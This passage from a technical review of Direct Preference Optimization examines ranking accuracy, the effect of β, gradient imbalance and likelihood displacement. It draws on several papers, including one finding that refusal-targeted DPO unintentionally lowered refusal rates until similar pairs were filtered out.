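Ambiguous labels are the other common feature. Chen and colleagues observe that the chosen response is usually plainly better in the easy pairs, but often not in the hard ones. Their examples of pairs that should be easy to reverse, with gaps below half a nat, show how much the label matters. In one, a user asks whether Austria is a good place for a holiday, and the rejected response just repeats the question. The loss on this pair fell to 0.19, low enough for a reversal at β = 0.1. In another, a user wants to put heavy things inside a piano. The rejected response warns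 that this could cause damage, while the chosen one suggests calling it a "dumpster fire piano". The loss on this pair rose to 0.86. The model failed to learn the label, but most people would probably say that it still ranked the better response higher.

Label noise can't explain all the resistance, though. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, scored five responses per prompt with a reward model and kept only the prompts where the scores were well separated. They measured how closely each model's length-corrected ordering matched the reward model's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Ordinary DPO on pairs raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, but only from 0.439 to 0.448 for a model that started much higher.

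Other losses did better on the same data, but the absolute gains were small. The best one that Haldar and colleagues tried on the small Qwen model raised the correlation to 0.16 and the share of correctly ranked pairs from 51.6% to 56.7%. All of their losses still measure change against a reference model.

### How a smaller β changes the result

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) give the strongest evidence that DPO can reverse many preferences. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B on UltraFeedback with five values of β, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss each time. They then measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, adjusted for length.

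| β | Mistral ranking accuracy | Mistral AlpacaEval score | Tülu 2 ranking accuracy | Tülu 2 AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6 | 43.9% | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0 | 46.2% | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3 | 48.3% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1 | 53.6% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4 | 68.0% | Degenerate output |

At β = 0.1, the results agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Mistral's gain of 6 points is a net reversal of about 11% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly, and Tülu 2's gain is a net reversal of about 4%. But at β = 0.005, Mistral's accuracy rises by 27 points, so training reversed at least 48% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Training can therefore reverse many wrong rankings in practice, and how many depends heavily on β, which the developer chooses.

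The models that reversed the most pairs did not give the best answers. Mistral scored highest at β = 0.01 and Tülu 2 at 0.02. As β fell below those values, ranking accuracy kept rising but answer quality dropped. Liu and colleagues found that a small β let the model drastically change the probabilities of a few tokens. Among the common tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and the models' answers grew longer.

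### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues had seen the same divergence within a single training run. They saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one pass through HH-RLHF, used each checkpoint to generate 500 responses to training prompts, and had GPT-4 compare these with responses from the reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the checkpoint's response. They also recorded how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

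Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. After the weights had moved a certain distance, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss was still decreasing on both the training and test data, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the fall in win rate.

In a second experiment they changed how much the reference model counts. They multiplied the reference gap by a number γ, which gives the margin

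m = β · (ℓ + γc)

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. With γ = 0, the reference drops out of the loss, and a wrongly ranked pair starts with a loss above 0.693 and reverses when the loss falls to 0.693. A larger γ makes reversal harder. If c is 10 nats and β is 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.313 for the pair to reverse when γ is 1, and to 0.127 when γ is 2.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and measured the best model for each. For values of 1.25 and above, where the reference has the most influence, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With a weaker reference, the two did not reliably move together. They suggest that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model acquires before preference training.

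Liu and colleagues' comparison supports this at γ = 0. A loss with no reference model gave Mistral a ranking accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 60.5% for their best DPO model, but it also gave a lower AlpacaEval score (12.8 against 16.3) and answers about twice as long.

A model can also rank every pair in its data correctly and still produce worse answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three responses, where people slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The starting model produces only A and B, and already favours A. Pairs sampled from it never include C, so the DPO loss can fall while the model moves most of its probability to C, the response people like least. Ranking accuracy stays perfect because A remains more likely than B.

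### Newer models and data the model wrote itself

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, setting β to 0.01. The trained model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly. They also tested whether a better reference model would solve the problem. Without a length correction, even a version of Llama-3-8B already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly.

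Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, sets the reference gap to zero on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly and leaves it unchanged on the rest. This is like using γ = 0 for the first group and γ = 1 for the second. With all other settings the same, ranking accuracy rose 4.5 points to 60.4%, and GPT-4 preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. A model can therefore reverse more preferences and also give better answers, at least for a gain of this size. Yuan and colleagues warn that when the reference is right and the label is wrong, HyPO may amplify the error.

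The results that look most favourable to DPO come from *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025). It reports DPO accuracies on UltraFeedback of 65% and 70% for two models previously fine-tuned only on example answers, and 79% and 82% for two instruction-tuned models. For DPO, each instruction-tuned model was trained on on-policy data, meaning responses it had written itself. A separate reward model picked the best and worst of five attempts at each prompt.

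On-policy data should make reversal easier, since a model is less likely to assign very low probabilities to its own responses, and smaller gaps in probability take less change to reverse. But the results can't be used to confirm this, because Deng and colleagues don't list the models' accuracy before DPO alongside these figures, so the number of reversals is unknown. They define ranking accuracy by raw probability, yet their DPO figures are closer to the reward accuracies of 72% to 78% that Liu and colleagues measured than to any ranking accuracy for DPO at a similar β. If Deng and colleagues scored DPO by its implicit reward, the figures don't measure reversal.

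Later work has thus partly replicated the result on newer models. No study clearly contradicts it, and none tests it well on on-policy data. The later papers report overall accuracy, not the share of initially wrong pairs that reversed. All the ranking results come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Whether reversal is worth pursuing

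Chen and colleagues note that a model could become excellent at telling preferred responses from rejected ones and still write poor text, so they don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They study it because many methods aim to raise it and because it shows what the training is doing.

Most pairs also contain two responses that the model would almost never produce word for word. If one has a probability of 10⁻⁴³ and the other 10⁻⁶⁰, swapping their order has no direct effect on what users see. Training on such a pair helps only if the model learns something more general from it, such as a tendency to give accurate answers, and it can learn this even if the pair's order stays the same. This may be why DPO made Zephyr a much better chat model while hardly changing its ranking accuracy.

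Reversal matters more when the rejected response is something the model is likely to say. If a model usually agrees with a user's false claim, and the chosen response is a correction, a positive margin isn't enough, because the model may still agree most of the time. The developer needs the correction to become more likely than the agreement, and should check the model's answers to see whether it has.

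## What the mathematics says about the weight of rejected responses

The claim that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss rests on its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a probability changes. As the margin grows, the loss falls at the rate σ(−m). The margin contains β log π⁺ and −β log π⁻, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the trained model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The slope of log π is 1/π, so

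∂loss/∂π⁺ = −β · σ(−m) / π⁺

∂loss/∂π⁻ = +β · σ(−m) / π⁻

The two expressions differ only in their signs and denominators, so the pull on the rejected response is π⁺/π⁻ times as strong as the pull on the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, the upward pull on the chosen response is 0.125 and the downward pull on the rejected one is 0.5, which is 4 times as strong. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, come from the formulas, not from published results.

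Feng, Qin and colleagues made this argument in April 2024 in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. They used this to explain why DPO models seemed better at avoiding bad answers than at producing good ones, and why the results depended so much on the quality of the training before DPO.

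Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) derived the ratio in the form given above in *3D-Properties*, and showed that as π⁻ approaches zero with β below 1, the gradient for the rejected response grows without bound and the gradient for the chosen one approaches zero. They expected DPO to degrade into only suppressing rejected responses. But the chosen response's gradient shrinks slowly. With β at 0.1 and the chosen probability unchanged, the rejected probability has to fall by a factor of 10 billion for σ(−m) to drop from 0.5 to 0.09.

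Feng and colleagues' ratio is slightly different because they took gradients with respect to π/π₀ instead of π. The pull on the rejected response is then e^(m/β) times the pull on the chosen one. This ratio is 1 at the start of training and exceeds 1 only for pairs on which training has made the margin positive, although they state that the imbalance holds for any pair. The ratio in raw probabilities exceeds 1 only when the model ranks the pair correctly, so rejected responses don't dominate the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. For example, if the reference probabilities are 0.01 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, the pull on the chosen response starts out 8 times as strong.

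### The argument from loss contours

Cho and colleagues argue instead from a plot of the loss against the probabilities of the chosen response (π⁺) and the rejected response (π⁻). Their reference model gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest along the edge where π⁻ is close to zero, because π⁺/π⁻ goes to infinity as π⁻ goes to zero, for any fixed π⁺ above zero.

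With β at 0.1, raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.9 and leaving the rejected one at 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.653. Cutting the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.04 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.000001 instead lowers the loss much more, to 0.335, although it makes the model ten times less likely to give the chosen response.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a general version of this for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. On the training pairs, all global minimisers of the DPO loss send the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio, measured against the reference, to infinity, and they share no other property. The chosen response's probability can shrink towards zero, as long as the rejected one's shrinks faster.

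The argument is correct about where the loss is low, and the asymmetry is real, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. A chosen response with a probability of 0.4, for example, can gain at most 0.92 nats.

But a probability of 0.4 is realistic for a one-word answer, not for a paragraph. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token can gain almost 100 nats. With β at 0.1, that gain alone could raise the margin to nearly 10 and reduce the loss to about 0.00005. For ordinary responses, the model could therefore get a very low loss just by making the chosen one more likely. The contour map shows that suppressing the rejected response is enough to get a low loss, but not that training will lower the loss that way.

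### The same gradient in log-probabilities

Training adjusts the model's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. When a parameter changes, the change in π is π times the change in log π. This factor of π cancels the 1/π in the gradients above. In terms of log-probabilities, the gradients are

∂loss/∂(log π⁺) = −β · σ(−m)

∂loss/∂(log π⁻) = +β · σ(−m)

They are equal and opposite at every point in training, whatever the two probabilities are. The factor of 4 has gone.

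We can test which description predicts a model's behaviour by using the simplest model that outputs probabilities. It has one score for each option, and training can change each score independently. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The options are the chosen response (probability 0.4), the rejected response (0.1) and all other responses together (0.5).

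In a softmax, log π⁺ − log π⁻ is just the difference between the two scores. One small training step therefore raises the chosen response's score by some amount δ, lowers the rejected one's by δ and leaves the third score alone. The total of the exponentials grows by a fraction (0.4 − 0.1)δ = 0.3δ, and this comes off every log-probability:

| | Chosen (0.4) | Rejected (0.1) | All others (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
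| Change in score | +δ | −δ | 0 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.7δ | −1.3δ | −0.3δ |
| Change in probability | +0.28δ | −0.13δ | −0.15δ |

The chosen response's probability rises by more than twice as much as the rejected one's falls, even though the gradient with respect to the rejected probability was 4 times as large. In general, the chosen response's log-probability changes by (1 − π⁺ + π⁻)δ, which is always positive. If training continues in this model, the chosen response's probability approaches 1.

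Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, accept that the gradients balance in log-probabilities, but hold that the imbalance in probabilities still matters because it reflects how fast the two probabilities change during training. In their example, the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the signal on the rejected response is five times as strong. In a softmax with independent scores, though, a small step that raises the chosen score by δ and lowers the rejected score by δ adds 0.092δ to the chosen probability and takes 0.022δ from the rejected one. The chosen probability therefore changes more, even though its gradient is smaller.

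A similar tension runs through Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, who call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses, including its tendency to favour responses outside the data. To analyse it, they assume that the scores of different responses move almost independently. Under that assumption, they prove that DPO moves the two scores in a pair by equal and opposite amounts, and that each response's log-probability changes in proportion to

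w − (average of w over all responses, weighted by their probabilities)

Here w is the net push on a response from all the comparisons that include it. With pushes of +1 and −1, the formula gives the same +0.7, −1.3 and −0.3 as the table. A response that appears in no comparison has w = 0, so it rises only when the weighted average is negative. For a single pair, that happens when the rejected response is more probable than the chosen one, and the chosen response still rises.

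When a prompt has several pairs, one chosen response can lose probability to another that the loss pushes up more strongly. With one pair per prompt and independent scores, the DPO loss never lowers the chosen response's probability, so although the loss permits likelihood displacement, something else has to cause it.

### How shared parameters cause displacement

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the text so far. It also has a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Changing the hidden state changes every token's score at once, so the scores of different responses are linked.

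Suppose the answers are single tokens with the same probabilities as before. Give the chosen token the vector (1, 0), the rejected token (0.9, −1) and the remaining option (0, 1), and let training change only the hidden state. The DPO gradient moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, which is (0.1, 1). This direction has little to do with the chosen token and a lot to do with the third option:

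| Change in log-probability | Chosen (0.4) | Rejected (0.1) | All others (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | +0.70δ | −1.30δ | −0.30δ |
| Shared hidden state | −0.35δ | −1.36δ | +0.55δ |

Both rows have the same loss, starting probabilities and gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities, and the margin grows in both. The only change in the second row is how the parameters connect the responses, and this makes the chosen response's probability fall.

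Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove a result of this kind for a model whose hidden states and token vectors are both trainable. For a single pair of one-token answers, training pushes the chosen token's log-probability down more when its vector overlaps with the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. When the two answers are similar, this subtraction cancels most of what they share. The remainder may point towards a token with an unrelated or even opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

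Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a rule that covers any model. Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π⁺ with respect to all the parameters, and g⁻ the gradient of log π⁻. After one small step,

change in log π⁺ ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in log π⁻ ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where C is the learning rate times βσ(−m), ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, and g⁺·g⁻ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. The chosen response falls when the overlap g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². If the overlap is larger than ‖g⁻‖² instead, both responses rise, including the rejected one. The margin grows in every case.

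In the independent-score example, ‖g⁺‖² is 0.62, ‖g⁻‖² is 1.22 and the overlap is −0.08, which reproduces the changes of +0.7 for the chosen response and −1.3 for the rejected one. The chosen response would fall only if the overlap exceeded 0.62. The rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often saw in real models. When the overlap is large, this difference in length makes the two responses more likely to fall together than to rise together.

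Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also prove that if the answers are single tokens and training changes only the final layer, the chosen response's probability rises. With the hidden state frozen, each token's score depends only on its own vector, so the scores are independent again. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding of displacement on single-token answers, because in their analysis the hidden state changes too.

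In longer responses, the gradients can overlap in more places. In one test pair from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response replaces "Positive" with "Negative". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". Each push is smaller when the word's probability is already higher. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, the upward push on its score is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2.

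If the two positions share their scores completely, the downward push is larger than the upward one, and the word becomes less likely in both responses. With only one alternative at that position, the word's log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.02δ. These falls add up, so a longer shared ending produces a larger total fall. Thirty-five such words would cancel the gain of 0.7δ on the word "Positive", and any more would make the chosen response as a whole less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that the model gives each shared word at least as high a probability after the chosen word as after the rejected one.

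For whole responses, Razin and colleagues reduce the effect to a score that developers can compute before training. They add up the hidden states along each response to get H⁺ and H⁻, and the score is

H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This is the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with hidden states in place of gradients. A pair with a high score is likely to cause displacement. The score can be high because the two responses are similar or because the rejected one is much longer. Length matters because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other.

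Some of the lost probability goes to whatever the model already finds most likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, call this "squeezing" and attribute it to continued suppression of rejected responses that are already very improbable. With a softmax, lowering one token's log-probability on its own raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the gradient for the chosen token cancels this effect and the other scores do not change, as in the first table. Once the two responses diverge, their contexts differ and the cancellation is incomplete. Shared parameters can then carry the effect to the chosen response.

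*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead attributes displacement to the KL divergence behind DPO. Each divergence gives a version of the loss defined by a function of t = π/π₀. For ordinary DPO the function is t log t, which has its minimum at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. According to this theory, a minimum below 1 makes the responses in the training data lose probability under mild conditions, and a lower minimum makes displacement more likely. But the choice of divergence can't be enough to cause displacement, because the chosen response gains probability in the independent-score example, which uses the ordinary DPO loss. The choice might still affect how severe displacement becomes in a model with shared parameters.

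### Whether the gradient explodes

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, go further than most critics. They write the gradient with respect to the parameters as

−β · σ(−m) · ( ∇π⁺/π⁺ − ∇π⁻/π⁻ )

and argue that its size becomes extremely large as π⁻ approaches zero, because of the division by π⁻. They use this to explain why chosen responses lose probability. Cho and colleagues likewise warn of unbounded updates.

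The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because ∇π⁻ equals π⁻ times ∇log π⁻ and so shrinks as π⁻ shrinks. In the independent-score example, the length of the whole gradient is √2 · β · σ(−m), which is 0.071 at the start of training when β is 0.1. If the rejected probability then falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ while the chosen one stays the same, 1/π⁻ rises from 10 to 10¹¹, but the length of the gradient falls to 0.013.

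A weaker version of the claim holds. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores is larger when the token is improbable than when it is nearly certain, but its length can't exceed √2. The gradient with respect to the network's parameters also depends on how strongly they affect the scores and on how many tokens the response has. It can become large for those reasons, but not because of division by a tiny probability.

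*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* confirms this for a softmax over two responses. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that the rejected probability falls at a rate proportional to

β · σ(−m) · π⁻ · (1 − π⁻)

As the rejected response's probability π⁻ becomes small, it falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to π⁻. A rejected response at 0.001 loses probability about 90 times more slowly than one at 0.1, and the drop in σ(−m) slows it further.

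They also show that the log-ratio between the responses grows only as the logarithm of training time. With β at 0.1, each further 10 nats requires about 2.7 times as much total training. These results assume very small steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which most developers use, rescale the gradients, so small gradients don't always mean small updates. Xu and colleagues treat this as a change in the speed of training that leaves the general pattern of growth intact.

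### What the loss cannot detect

Shared parameters can push the chosen response down because the loss does nothing to prevent it. Multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, and with it the margin and the loss. Suppose the three probabilities in the example move like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
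| After a common shift | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.693 |

The model has become ten times less likely to give either response, but the DPO loss on the pair is still exactly log 2. RLHF's penalty would reflect this change, because it uses KL(model ‖ reference), which is about 0.49 nats. KL(reference ‖ model), which averages over the reference model's responses, is about 0.83 nats.

The DPO gradient doesn't counter this shift either, because in the softmax the shift amounts to raising the score of "all others" by log 19, or 2.94, and the gradient for that score is zero. With independent scores, DPO wouldn't cause the shift, but it also wouldn't counter one from another source, such as another training pair or a second loss acting on the same parameters.

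*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), known as the PRO paper, calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination". It traces the cause to a shortcut in the usual form of the loss. The idea is easiest to see on a single pair. If α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, the average loss on the pair can be rewritten as

−(α − ½) · m + ½ · [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ]

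The first part, which PRO calls the optimiser, uses the preference labels. It is proportional to m, so it splits into a separate term for each response's log-probability. The second part, the regulariser, doesn't contain α. It is lowest when m is zero, so it holds the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to its reference value.

In the full theoretical loss, the regulariser covers every pair of responses that could be sampled for comparison, but ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs. PRO identifies this simplification as the source of the underdetermination. Because the regulariser needs no labels, developers can extend it to responses that nobody has compared, which restores some control over absolute probabilities.

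In the example, that means also comparing the chosen response with "all others". The common shift reduces the ratio between them by a factor of 19, which raises the regulariser on this comparison from 0.693 to 1.523 when β is 1, but only to 0.704 when β is 0.1. The wider regulariser therefore penalises the shift, but only weakly at the small values of β that developers often use.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also supports the diagnosis. It proves that the theoretical DPO loss, which compares all possible responses, has exactly one optimum. Adding the same amount to every response's log-probability would leave that loss unchanged too, but the probabilities have to sum to 1, so no such shift is possible. The compared responses can shift together only when other responses are missing from the comparisons and can absorb the change in probability. Preference datasets usually contain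 one pair, or at most a handful of responses, for each prompt, so almost all possible responses are missing.

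## What training runs show about rejected responses, and when harm follows

In real training runs, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and the rejected one falls faster. The consequences vary widely. Some models refused fewer dangerous requests after training, while others wrote better code even though the chosen responses had become less likely.

### Cho and colleagues' two experiments

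Cho and colleagues first built a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. For every prompt they picked one preference pair at random, leaving the other two responses unused. They then trained a small network with random starting weights on these pairs using DPO. The probabilities of the rejected responses went to zero, and those of the chosen responses also fell. The unused responses gained probability, most clearly on two of the four prompts.

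If every response had an independent score, DPO couldn't have lowered the chosen responses' probabilities with one pair per prompt. The layers that all four prompts share therefore probably caused the fall. But the paper's appendix describes two chosen and two rejected responses for each prompt. In that case every response would be in the data, and one chosen response could simply have lost probability to the other.

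The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen 0.5B, which Cho and colleagues trained for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, the rejected one more sharply, and the combined probability of the two responses also declined. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 372. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the trained model kept repeating the same line of algebra.

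These settings are extreme. The model saw each pair 100 times, and the learning rate was 50 to 100 times as high as in the paper's main experiments, which made at most three passes through the full dataset. In those experiments, DPO raised the 0.5B model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 23.0 to 25.3. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The large KL divergence also can't be due to rejected responses alone. When Cho and colleagues added ordinary training on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, the chosen probability rose towards 100%, but the KL divergence reached 347. With their repaired loss, which was designed to limit the influence of rejected responses, it still ended at 177. Much of the divergence therefore seems to come from training so heavily on so little data.

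### Harmless and harmful displacement

When a chosen response loses probability, the effect on users depends on which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To see both kinds in a simple setting, they used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, which it answers in a single token. They first gave each model ordinary training on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on just one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-2B, from Google, are small open models.

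| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

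The size of the fall in a token's probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the first row, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but much of it went to versions of the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. Gemma's "No" lost only 0.21, but some of that went to the opposite answer. The harm occurs when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, as Razin and colleagues' theory about similar internal representations predicts.

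Displacement can occur even when an 8-billion-parameter model trains on one pair of single-token answers. Earlier explanations blamed large datasets, long responses or models too small to fit the data. These may make displacement worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

### How training on refusals made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same effect could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and used DPO to train them to refuse more. The prompts were unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and when both answers were of the same kind, a reward model picked the preferred one.

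Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The falls on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded the models for being helpful, so the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain this result.

The preference pairs caused the problem. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On such a pair, DPO trains the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never", and some of the probability that refusals lose goes to answers that comply. Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals both tended to have higher similarity scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either of these two kinds alone also lowered the refusal rate.

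Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% had much the same effect, but keeping more made the refusal rates fall again. Adding ordinary training on the chosen responses also stopped the refusal rates from falling, but raised them less than filtering did.

Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is drastic and may be unnecessary elsewhere. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding pairs that are difficult or cause displacement. Its method schedules the pairs by difficulty and, in a test with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, outperformed several losses that other researchers designed to prevent displacement. However, UltraFeedback is general chat data, where a displaced answer is less likely to be dangerous.

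### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another account of where the probability goes. It identifies a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of a rejected response mainly raises the probability of whatever was already most likely under the model.

How strong the effect is depends on how likely the rejected response was to begin with. Suppose there are four possible next tokens and a training step only pushes down the rejected one:

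| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, with an unlikely rejected token | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.15δ | −0.50δ | −0.61δ | −1.64δ |
| Probability, with a likely rejected token | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.48δ | +0.16δ | +0.10δ | −0.41δ |

When the rejected token is likely, all the alternatives gain probability, but when its probability is only 1%, A gains and everything else loses, including B and C, which appear in no comparison. Repeating steps of the second kind many times concentrates the model's probability on A. This might explain why Cho and colleagues' model got stuck on one line of algebra.

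*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already rates as clearly wrong. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can still be disproportionately large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this type of analysis to a reinforcement learning method and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update, much as Razin and colleagues' score does for harmful pairs.

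Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues disagree because the chosen response never loses probability in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has single-token answers and a frozen hidden state.

The refusal experiment also fits the similarity account better. When a model refuses three-quarters of unsafe requests, its most likely answer is usually a refusal, so squeezing alone would tend to make refusals more common. Razin and colleagues found that refusals became less common.

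### Similar pairs and off-policy data

Whether chosen responses lose probability depends more on how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair than on how similar they look to a human reader. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by their similarity score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Sorting by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, predicted almost none of this. Two refusals in quite different words can therefore be a riskier pair than two answers that differ by a few words, if the model represents the refusals in nearly the same way.

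It is less clear that harm depends on off-policy data, meaning responses from a source other than the model in training. The main evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained the 13B and 33B versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model, on mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy pairs, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from an older Qwen model as rejected ones. The scores below are the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, and the log-probabilities are averages per token.

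| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change in score, 13B | Change in score, 33B | Change in chosen log-probability, 13B | Change in chosen log-probability, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | +4.9 | +3.0 | −0.050 | −0.003 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.051 | +0.158 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | −3.9 | 0.0 | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| Dataset | Qwen | −5.4 | +2.1 | +0.085 | +0.057 |

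On-policy pairs gave the best results for both models, even though they were the only pairs whose chosen responses became less probable. Selecting a dataset by chosen log-probability alone would therefore have led to a worse dataset.

Yan and colleagues attribute the on-policy advantage to the rejected responses, whose probability fell most slowly in the on-policy case. This doesn't explain the other three rows. For the 13B model, the probability of rejected responses fell fastest in the second row, which has the second-best score.

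The evidence against off-policy data is also weaker than it looks. The 13B model's "on-policy" responses came from the 33B model, and the 13B model gave them a much lower average log-probability per token (−0.92) than the 33B model did (−0.36). The 13B model's large gain may therefore partly reflect learning from a stronger model. Only the 33B model was trained on truly on-policy data, and fully off-policy data worked nearly as well for it. The datasets that mixed sources did worse, but only on the test set that was unlike the training problems. On problems like those in training, all four datasets improved the 33B model.

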